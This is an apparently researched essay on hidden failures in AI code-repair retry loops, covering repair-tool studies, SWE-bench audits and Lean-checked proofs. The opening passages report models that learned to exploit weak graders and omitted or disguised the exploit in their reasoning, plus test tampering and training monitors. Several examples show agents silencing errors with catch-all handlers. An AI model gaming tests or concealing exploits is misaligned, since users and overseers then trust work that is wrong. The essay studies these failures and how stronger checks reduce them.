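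Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard contest problems, all four models passed the weak program increasingly often. When the instructions described the weaknesses, the pass rate on the strict program stayed near zero. When the models learned about the weaknesses from documents, a gap opened between the two pass rates, and known exploits accounted for most of it. Instructions that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. In the document version, two of the models left the exploit out of their written reasoning, or presented it as legitimate, in nearly every case. The other two did so about 30% of the time. These results show that a weak reward can teach a model to hide exploits when it has been given information about the weaknesses, but they don't show how often models discover such weaknesses themselves.

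In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, changed the reward in the other direction by adding a monitor to training. The monitor reads all of the model's actions in order and reduces the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair. On average across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 28.57% of tasks while using such a shortcut, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Passes without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so any pass that used a new shortcut it missed would count as clean. The team tried to limit this problem by reviewing recent runs and updating the monitor. Despite this limitation, such a large change after retraining is hard to explain if only the user's loop matters.

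The Qwen data also suggest that training doesn't encourage every shortcut equally. In environments that the team had already made harder to exploit, 72% of runs that retrieved an existing solution passed, compared with 60% of all runs and 47% of runs that tampered with the tests. These are correlations, and models may tamper more when a task is going badly, but a reward can only reinforce shortcuts that work.

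Rewarding a model only for passing tests can have side effects even when the model doesn't exploit the tests. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a small model trained this way to repair programs. Its average edit grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. It also became more likely to change programs that had no bugs, leaving 20.5% of them alone, down from 30.8%.

### Training as a longer selection loop

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) complicates the view that training teaches models to hide failures. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python problems, rewarding some copies using the original tests, about three per problem, and the others using about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. The original tests overstated the model's success by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the false positives they rewarded contained real bugs.

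These errors did not multiply during training, although by the simplified arithmetic for the payments script they could have. False positives were as common at the start as after 400 steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new problems, the two groups finished 0.2 points apart. Zhang concludes that the weak tests were probably selecting errors the model already made, not teaching it to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

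One likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common, so there was no general trick to learn. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. But a catch-all error handler will silence almost any crash, and so will many of the exploits that Hu and colleagues taught their models. If so, models learn to hide failures from weak tests when one trick works across many tasks, and otherwise weak tests just fail to remove ordinary mistakes. Zhang's models were very small and trained only briefly, so larger models might still find common tricks that these did not.

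Both views can be right, because training is itself a long selection loop. The main difference is that only training changes the model. The trained model determines p and q for every loop the user runs. Suppose p is 0.3 for some bug and training on weak tests has raised q from 0.01 to 0.1. The hidden share of accepted attempts is then 25% instead of 3%, on the first try and every later one. The user's loop adds the effect described earlier, in which the bugs that stay open longest are those where q is large relative to p.

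Greenblatt's experience fits this combination. He sees more cheating when he applies more AI labour to a task, including when he generates several attempts and keeps the best, though he notes that cheating may be more common anyway on tasks that need that much labour. He also points out that companies choose the training methods whose models behave best in use, which could favour models that still exploit the graders during training but don't show it afterwards.

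The user's loop can also feed back into training. *The Verification Horizon* describes training on records of engineers working with a coding assistant, using their replies to judge success. Accepting a result and moving straight to a new request can count as implicit approval. The owner of the payments script might glance at 47.50, suspect nothing and ask for the next feature. A developer who trains on that exchange would reward the model for code that skips the row.

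## The case that the loop is sound and the checks are weak

Defenders of the loop accept the arithmetic above but conclude that the check needs work, since hidden failures get through when a check accepts them. If q is zero, the loop returns no hidden failures, regardless of how many attempts it makes or what habits the model learned in training.

Programmers also worked by trial and error long before language models existed. They rarely write a correct program without running it, so they compile it, read the error, change something and try again. This doesn't usually make anyone distrust the result.

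### What feedback adds

Regenerating code without using the results of failed attempts wastes information. Suppose one of 1,000 files contains a fault. A loop that checks a random file each time, with repeats allowed, needs 1,000 tries on average to find the fault. A loop that skips files it has already checked needs about 500. If each test shows which half of the remaining files contains the fault, ten tests are enough.

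Defenders answer that a model can use an error message to silence the error only if the check allows it. If the payments test requires the right total, a script that skips the row that caused the error fails again. Its total is short by 12.50, the amount in that row, which gives the model a better clue. A second file with a different total would catch a script that just prints 60.00.

The comparison with human programmers is imperfect because someone debugging by hand usually knows roughly what the program should do, and may notice an absurd total even when every test passes. In an unattended loop, nobody checks what the tests leave out.

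### Writing the missing test

On this view, a hidden failure means that a test is missing, and someone can write it. Once the owner learns that the special-cased script crashes on 8,90, a test with that amount will catch the crash in every later attempt. *Agentic manual testing* (2026) quotes the developer Simon Willison on his version of this habit. When an agent tries out a program and finds something broken, he has the agent fix the fault and add a permanent test for it.

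This improves the check only after somebody has found the failure. In test-driven development, which the programmer Kent Beck pioneered, programmers write the tests before the code to try to catch failures earlier. In the strict form, which Willison describes in *Red/green TDD*, the agent writes a test, runs it to confirm that it fails (red), and then changes the code until it passes (green). For the payments script, the test would require a total of 60.00 and would fail at first because the script crashes.

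Willison stresses seeing the test fail first, because a test that already passes may not exercise the new code. Writing the test before the repair also helps, because someone who writes it afterwards might run the repaired script, see 47.50 and copy that into the test as the right answer.

Advocates think the method suits agents because it guards against their typical mistakes. Willison's examples are code that doesn't work and code that nothing uses. Agents also break features that used to work, which is why Beck calls the method a "superpower" in the interview *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025). The old objection was that tests take too long to write and rewrite, but Willison argued in February 2026 that this no longer holds because an agent can produce them in minutes.

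This advice comes from experienced practitioners rather than measurement, and the method can miss hidden failures. An agent that misreads the task can write the misreading into both the test and the code. For example, a test requiring the script to skip unreadable rows fails before the change and passes after it, even though skipping the rows hides a failure. In *Essays by Kent Beck*, Beck warns that when passing tests feel hollow, the suite may be checking the implementation instead of the behaviour.

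### Many attempts against an automatic check

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model gains from repeated, independent attempts. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the problems. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 56% of them. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%.

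Retrying could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. With the same agent software, one attempt per problem solved 24% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. These models are long out of date, but results like these made retrying look attractive.

The gains depended on having an automatic check. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers without using an answer key, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from picking the right answer for 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%, so these methods missed most of the extra right answers.

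Brown and colleagues also warned about flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same code on different runs. These affected 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Some attempts relied on the order of items in a Python set, which isn't fixed, and passed only when the order happened to be right. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a flaky test passes a wrong attempt one time in ten, 20 wrong attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one pass. Results were similar without the affected problems, but the 56% is still the share of problems where some attempt passed the tests, which may differ from the share the model actually fixed.

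The other warning concerned CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. Of 122 problems with known correct solutions in Python, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some tests required one particular output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs the problem ruled out. Such tests lower p, the chance of an acceptable true fix, so they can raise the hidden share even if they never accept a wrong program.

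The experiment did not directly test feedback, because every attempt was independent. Brown and colleagues expected that showing the model its test results would improve the solutions.

### A compiler built against its tests

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a loop on a far larger scale. Carlini had 16 Claude agents, each in an endless loop much like Ralph, write a C compiler from scratch, which is a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

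Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the check must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He gathered existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and watched for mistakes so he could design tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on each change.

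The Linux kernel caused a different problem, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the files, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. This is close to the search by halves described earlier, and it worked because GCC was known to be correct.

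The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it is not a full replacement for GCC. For one early stage of starting Linux on some processors, the code it generated was almost twice the permitted size, so it calls GCC instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. Attempts to fix the remaining limits frequently broke something else. Carlini also warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily see tests pass and assume the work is finished, when it rarely is.

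The project is good evidence that a loop with strong checks can produce something substantial, but it had unusual advantages that the owner of the payments script lacks. C has a detailed public standard and large existing test suites, and GCC could supply a right answer on demand.

### A check that accepts no wrong answer

Mathematics comes closest to a perfect check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof the same way no matter how many attempts failed before it.

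With q at zero, the chance that n independent tries end in a true proof is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is one in a thousand, 5,000 tries will produce a true proof 99% of the time. A late pass is no reason for suspicion here, though it would be on a hard bug.

AI systems used this in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of new results from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day.

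OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers from 6 October over a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code. That fits the argument, though a single sign error is weak evidence. OpenAI had warned in a note, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. He had made the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that it took months of repeated, expert-guided work. So long a search would be a reason to doubt a result checked only by an ordinary test suite, but mathematicians could accept this proof before anyone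 understood it because it was checked in Lean.

They still had to check that Lean had verified the right thing. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions for AI-written proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), went through all four within a day. Each has a counterpart in ordinary software:

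| Question | Check on the Riemann proof | Similar fault with the payments script |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library | The test only requires the run to finish |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | Nobody ran the tests |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version | The agent edited the test |
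| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it | A bug in the test software reports a pass |

Even in Lean, code can compile without proving what it should. The keyword "sorry" lets an unfinished proof compile, and an added axiom lets an author assume what the proof should establish. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms.

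The kernel is also software, so q is close to zero but not zero. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture that Lean accepted in July because of a bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Even a tiny q matters if someone sets a loop to prove a false statement, because p is then zero and anything the kernel accepts is a false positive. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a proof of its own consistency.

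### When the statement is wrong

A proof checker establishes that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. That slip is harmless because no valid proof of the false statement can exist, but a slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

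The October results show how much this step can involve. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

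Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. If so, Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. A valid formal proof of a correct formal statement would still be enough to establish the theorem.

The same distinction applies to programs. According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed its tests, and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this treatment because its central requirement, that unpacking a packed file must return the original, is easy to state. But an AI could also prove that the payments script never crashes on any file, and a catch-all error handler would make that proof easier. The proof would be valid, but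 the script would still give the wrong total of 47.50.

### The critics' reply

Critics of the loop answer that most software has no complete specification. The owner of the payments script never wrote down that commas mark decimals, or what should happen to a blank row or a refund. Tests therefore cover only a sample of what the owner wants. Suppose a script gives a wrong total on 1% of the files it processes. Twenty test files drawn at random would miss the fault 82% of the time, and 300 would miss it 5% of the time. A good tester does better by choosing awkward cases, but somebody still has to know the right total for each one.

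Better tools don't remove the work of deciding what the payments script should do with a refund. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, was generally impressed by Carlini's compiler. But in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) concludes that design and stewardship, which include decisions like this one, become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

Defenders can reply that human programmers face the same gap, and that a vague specification is a reason to write more tests, not to stop retrying. Experiments with richer tests, discussed later, measure how much this helps. But the critics' argument can hold even if tests are useful, because on a hard bug even a small q can exceed p. The dispute therefore depends on how often wrong changes pass real projects' test suites, compared with how often true fixes do.

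## Are wrong changes that pass easier to find than true fixes?

Researchers began measuring this in automated program repair, long before language models could repair software. Automated repair tools change a faulty program repeatedly until it passes its test suite. The early tools made their changes mechanically and were not trained on a reward, so they could not have learned to hide failures. Any hidden failures they produced came from the range of possible changes and the weakness of the tests.

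### How GenProg searches

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of GenProg, the best-known of these tools. This version starts with a C program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It then builds a set of random patches, each a short list of edits to the program.

GenProg is most likely to edit statements that only the failing tests run. It is a tenth as likely to choose a statement that passing tests also run, and it never chooses one that no test runs. It then deletes the chosen statement, inserts another one before it, or replaces it, each with equal probability. Any code it inserts is copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that programs often already contain the code needed to repair them.

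GenProg scores each patch by running the patched program on the tests the original program failed and a random sample of those it passed. Passing a test that the original failed counts double. Patches with higher scores are more likely to survive. GenProg then combines the edits from pairs of survivors and mutates every patch again. The search ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

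Suppose we ran GenProg on a C version of the payments script, with a test that only requires the script to finish. GenProg could pass the test by deleting the line that converts amounts to numbers. It could produce the right conversion only if suitable code already existed elsewhere in the script.

Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per successful run.

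### What the passing patches did

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). They also concluded that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to what the programs did, rather than bugs.

Most of GenProg's 414 patches did not produce the right output even on the test suite's inputs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without signalling an error, like the payments test that requires the run to finish. The test script for the PHP language was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a pass.

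Qi and colleagues set these patches aside and looked at the ones that gave the right output on every test. They did the same for two related tools, RSRepair, which makes random edits without evolving them, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. Nearly all the patches had the same effect as a single deletion, or as a single added command to leave a function or the program early:

| Tool | Passing patches | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct patches | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
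|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair (tried on 24 bugs) | 44 | 37 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | all | – | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues wrote a tool called Kali to demonstrate this. It can delete a line or block, make a condition always true or always false, or make a function return early. It cannot write new logic, yet it did at least as well as the other three tools.

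For GenProg, 105 of the 110 passing patches were wrong, a hidden share of 95%. Patches that delete code often pass because a test suite may have one test that triggers the fault in a feature and none that checks whether the feature works. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

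Deletion can also be the true fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from a PHP function that compares parts of two strings. Kali's patch does the same thing as the developers' repair, which removed an entire "if" statement. And some wrong deletions do little harm. In their retrospective on GenProg, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues recall a patch that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling replacements of single characters. When they replayed past traffic, the share of PHP requests with a changed response was not statistically different from zero.

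Stronger tests turned GenProg's hidden failures into visible ones, because its search could reach almost no true fixes. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After two more tests were added, it found none. In the probability model, q fell to about zero, and p had been about zero all along.

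### Tests the tools had not seen

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a first programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment and the other mostly generated by a tool to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg searched for patches using one suite, and the researchers then ran the patched programs on the other.

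GenProg found a patch that passed the instructor's tests in 26% of its runs. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out generated tests, and patches selected on more of the instructor's tests did better. When the researchers instead selected patches on the generated tests and held out the instructor's, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests, even though the generated suite covered every branch.

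The students overfitted too. They could submit repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, and their final versions often failed some of the generated tests. The tools did no worse than these beginners. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates may not carry over to real software, but the comparison somewhat supports the view that weak checks mislead whoever relies on them.

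A patch can fail held-out tests because it fixes only some of the failing inputs, or because it breaks inputs that used to work. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) call the first incomplete fixing and the second regression introduction, and a single patch can do both. In the payments script, the special case for "12,50" is an incomplete fix, because 8,90 still crashes. A change that reads commas as decimal marks and drops every point would read 12,50 correctly but introduce a regression by turning 7.50 into 750.

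Smith and colleagues found that the risk of regressions depended on the program's initial quality. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. A program that fails most of its tests has less working behaviour to break. Most real software that people want to repair is closer to the programs that pass most of their tests.

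Tests that catch regressions are also easier to add than tests that catch incomplete fixes. A tool can generate tests for regressions by recording what the program does now and requiring it to keep doing that. This doesn't work for an incomplete fix, because the current behaviour is the fault. Yu and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. A generated test for 10 and 8 would record 2 as the right answer, so someone who knows the answer should be 18 has to supply it.

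### Counting every patch that passes

GenProg stopped at the first patch that passed, so its results don't show how many others would have passed. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, which try a much better range of edits. They used 69 of the GenProg bugs, leaving out the 36 that were deliberate changes. For 45 of the 69, no version of either tool could have produced a correct patch, so any patch that passed would have been a hidden failure.

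On the remaining 24 bugs, they let the tools search for up to 12 hours each and kept every patch that passed. With SPR's standard settings, the results were:

| Program | Tests in the suite | Passing patches | Correct patches | Wrong patches per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (13 bugs) | 8,471 | 197 | 15 | 12 |
| Other programs (11 bugs) | 12 to 773 | 2,558 | 8 | 319 |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's far larger test suite, which let through only correct patches for three bugs. This is good evidence that stronger checks help. But a tool that picked at random from PHP's passing patches would still have returned a hidden failure 92% of the time.

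These figures are the best support for the claim that wrong changes are easier to find, but they count patches, whereas p and q are probabilities. Even a large number of wrong patches does little damage if the tool rarely proposes them. Prophet, for example, searches the same patches as SPR, but it uses a model trained on human programmers' repairs to try the patches most likely to be correct first. On the 24 bugs, Prophet's first passing patch was correct 15 times and wrong 7 times, a hidden share of 32%. SPR, which orders patches by hand-written rules, was correct 11 times and wrong 10 times.

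Prophet's advantage shrank when Long and Rinard gave it more patches to choose from. The widest search space contained correct patches for all 24 bugs, up from 19. But the first patch to pass the tests was now correct for only 6 bugs and wrong for 11, and Prophet ran out of time on the other 7. Widening the search added a few correct patches and many more wrong ones that passed the tests before Prophet reached a correct one.

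A language model can write any program, so its search space is even larger. It was also trained on far more human code than Prophet was. Its ratio of q to p therefore depends on whether that training steers it toward good repairs strongly enough to outweigh the number of wrong programs that would pass.

### Later repair tools

Hidden failures stayed common as repair tools improved. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) gathered 638 passing patches that 14 tools had written for real bugs in Java programs. Earlier researchers had judged 381 of them (60%) wrong. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) still describe wrong patches that pass as a key concern in the field.

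The 60% depends on human judgement, which is unreliable here. Ye and colleagues found 10 wrong patches that their assessors had called correct. In another case, three tools had produced the same patch. One team had labelled it "correct", another "overfitting" and the third "unknown", and a panel of outside experts had agreed with "overfitting". After discussing it by email, the second and third teams concluded that the patch was correct.

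Researchers usually compare a patch with the developers' repair, and the GenProg retrospective argues that this is probably too strict. Unlike the developers' repair, one GenProg patch limited a server program to 127 kinds of request. The program defines only 30, so in practice the two behave identically. Counting every difference from the developers' repair as a failure would overstate q.

### Language models on SWE-bench

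Tests are also the usual way to judge repairs by language models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects, which OpenAI had developers screen for unfair tests. An agent proposes a change based on a problem's description, and the benchmark then runs the tests that each project's developers changed or added for their own repair. The agent doesn't see these tests, so the results are closer to p and q for one attempt than to the output of a loop.

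Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked the passing changes from three of the best agents at the time. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' repair touched. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing changes failed.

They then had a small language model try to write tests on which an agent's change and the human repair behaved differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing changes. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these changes by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing changes were wrong.

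One of the wrong changes closely resembles GenProg's deletions. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with ordinary coordinates could trigger the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" if the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation was off. The agent's change removed the error but also let SymPy accept a point with an imaginary coordinate.

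Still, wrong passing changes were much rarer relative to correct ones than they were with GenProg. Wang and colleagues report that wrong changes inflated the agents' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. If those points are 11% of the passes, p was about 0.52 and q about 0.06, which is about eight correct changes for every wrong one. GenProg had 21 wrong passing patches for every correct one. The bugs and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the benchmarks alone are unlikely to explain a change this large.

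### What maintainers would merge

Passing hidden tests is easier than satisfying a project's maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

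The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree, standards change, and some decisions are a matter of taste. To adjust for this, the researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% scored 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test pass rates before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even allowing for the noise in the maintainers' decisions, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

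The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Many rejections were for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These changes may still be true fixes, just as a payments script that takes forty clumsy lines to parse the comma correctly still gives the right total. Only the other two reasons point to hidden failures, so the share of hidden failures was probably well below half.

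The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that area.

But finishing touches alone don't explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and about 85% of the human changes scored above 80%. When every change above 80% was counted as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their pass rates.

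The agents had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work after the review the way a human contributor normally would, so the researchers don't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Some conditions favoured the agents, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and never saw leftover debugging files. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so they may have missed some faults.

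### Tests that are too weak or too strict

The benchmark tests can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

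Only some of these tasks let wrong changes through. The agents' review judged that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, and the engineers estimated 9.4%. Other tasks had tests that required details the description never mentioned, or descriptions that suggested the wrong behaviour. Such tasks reject working code, so they lower p, as the faulty tests in CodeContests did.

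### Estimates for current models

No one has published separate measurements of p and q for the strongest models of late 2026, but the audit allows a rough estimate. Suppose a model passes 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, with hidden failures on every task the engineers counted as having weak tests and on no others. Then q is about 0.09, p is about 0.71, and 12% of the passes are hidden failures. The true share could be lower, because a model can write a complete fix even when the tests are weak. It could also be higher, because OpenAI looked closely only at the tasks its filter had flagged.

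Real projects may be less favourable than the benchmarks, which come from well-maintained projects whose developers wrote a test for each repair. The owner of the payments script may have no tests at all. Jain also found at Cursor that some models pass benchmark tasks by looking up the published repair, which private code doesn't have.

For a typical benchmark problem, wrong changes that pass are no longer easier to find than true fixes. But the averages are a poor guide to the bugs that people retry most. Suppose that for half of a set of bugs, an attempt has a 0.94 chance of being a true fix (p) and a 0.02 chance of being a wrong change that passes (q), and that for the other half both chances are 0.10. The averages are 0.52 and 0.06, the same as for the agents that Wang and colleagues studied, but for the harder bugs, half of the changes that pass are hidden failures.

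## Does the share of hidden failures grow with more attempts?

If some bugs are much harder than others, code that passes on a late attempt should be a hidden failure more often than code that passes straight away. Researchers have tested this by regenerating code until it passes one set of tests, then checking the accepted code with another set.

With more attempts, the hidden share can rise, the returns can fall, and the true score (the number of bugs really fixed) can fall, each without the others. Suppose the owner of the payments script has 100 bugs. First attempts close 60 of them, 6 with hidden failures. Later attempts close another 10, 5 with hidden failures. The hidden share of newly accepted code has risen from 10% to 50%, and the returns have fallen, because many more attempts closed far fewer bugs. But the true score has risen from 54 to 59. It falls only if the loop replaces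 working code with something worse. This can happen many times when a loop keeps revising code to raise a score, but rarely when it stops as soon as the code passes.

### Short problems with two sets of tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of hidden failures on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Each problem comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote much larger test suites for both sets. Stroebl's team accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to judge whether it was correct. For each model, they used at least 200 independent programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, with no feedback between attempts.

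The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. Even with unlimited attempts, the weakest models' accepted programs would be right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Most of this effect came from problems with poor tests. For example, one problem was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one accepted program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

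The share of hidden failures also rose with more attempts, as the probability model predicts for a mixture of easy and hard problems. The rise was sharp for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. In the probability model, a gradual rise would mean that a language model's accepted programs were wrong nearly as often on easy problems as on hard ones, or that its problems didn't divide as clearly into easy and hard.

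To work out when to stop, they gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and counted an unsolved problem as 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even ignoring the expense of generating the attempts. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero, because even the first did more harm than good. Earlier studies of retrying had no penalty for false positives, and under that assumption more attempts never hurt. The models are long out of date, so the limit of five is mainly of historical interest.

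### Real projects, with feedback

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 449 real problems from SWE-bench Verified. New bug reports rarely come with a test, so they had a model write one from each report. The loop checked the code against this generated test and gave the model feedback on what had gone wrong. They then evaluated the result with the projects' own tests, which were not used in the loop.

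If the first repair failed the generated test, the loop revised the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. The repairs that passed only after this were wrong far more often:

| Model | Passed at once | Of these, wrong | Passed only after the loop | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |

One of the wrong repairs resembles skipping the row in the payments script. Django, a framework for building websites, was displaying some stored values in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The revised code converted each value to JSON, but when conversion failed, it caught the error and displayed the placeholder for an empty field. It passed the generated test but failed the hidden one, which included a value that can't be converted and required the page to show it anyway.

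These figures support the prediction that late passes are less trustworthy, but 22 late passes per model is a small sample. The figures also don't show that feedback caused the rise in hidden failures. Only problems that the first repair had failed to solve reached the loop, so they were probably harder, and independent attempts might have produced a similar rise. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude and told it only whether the code had passed, 13 of 18 late passes were still wrong.

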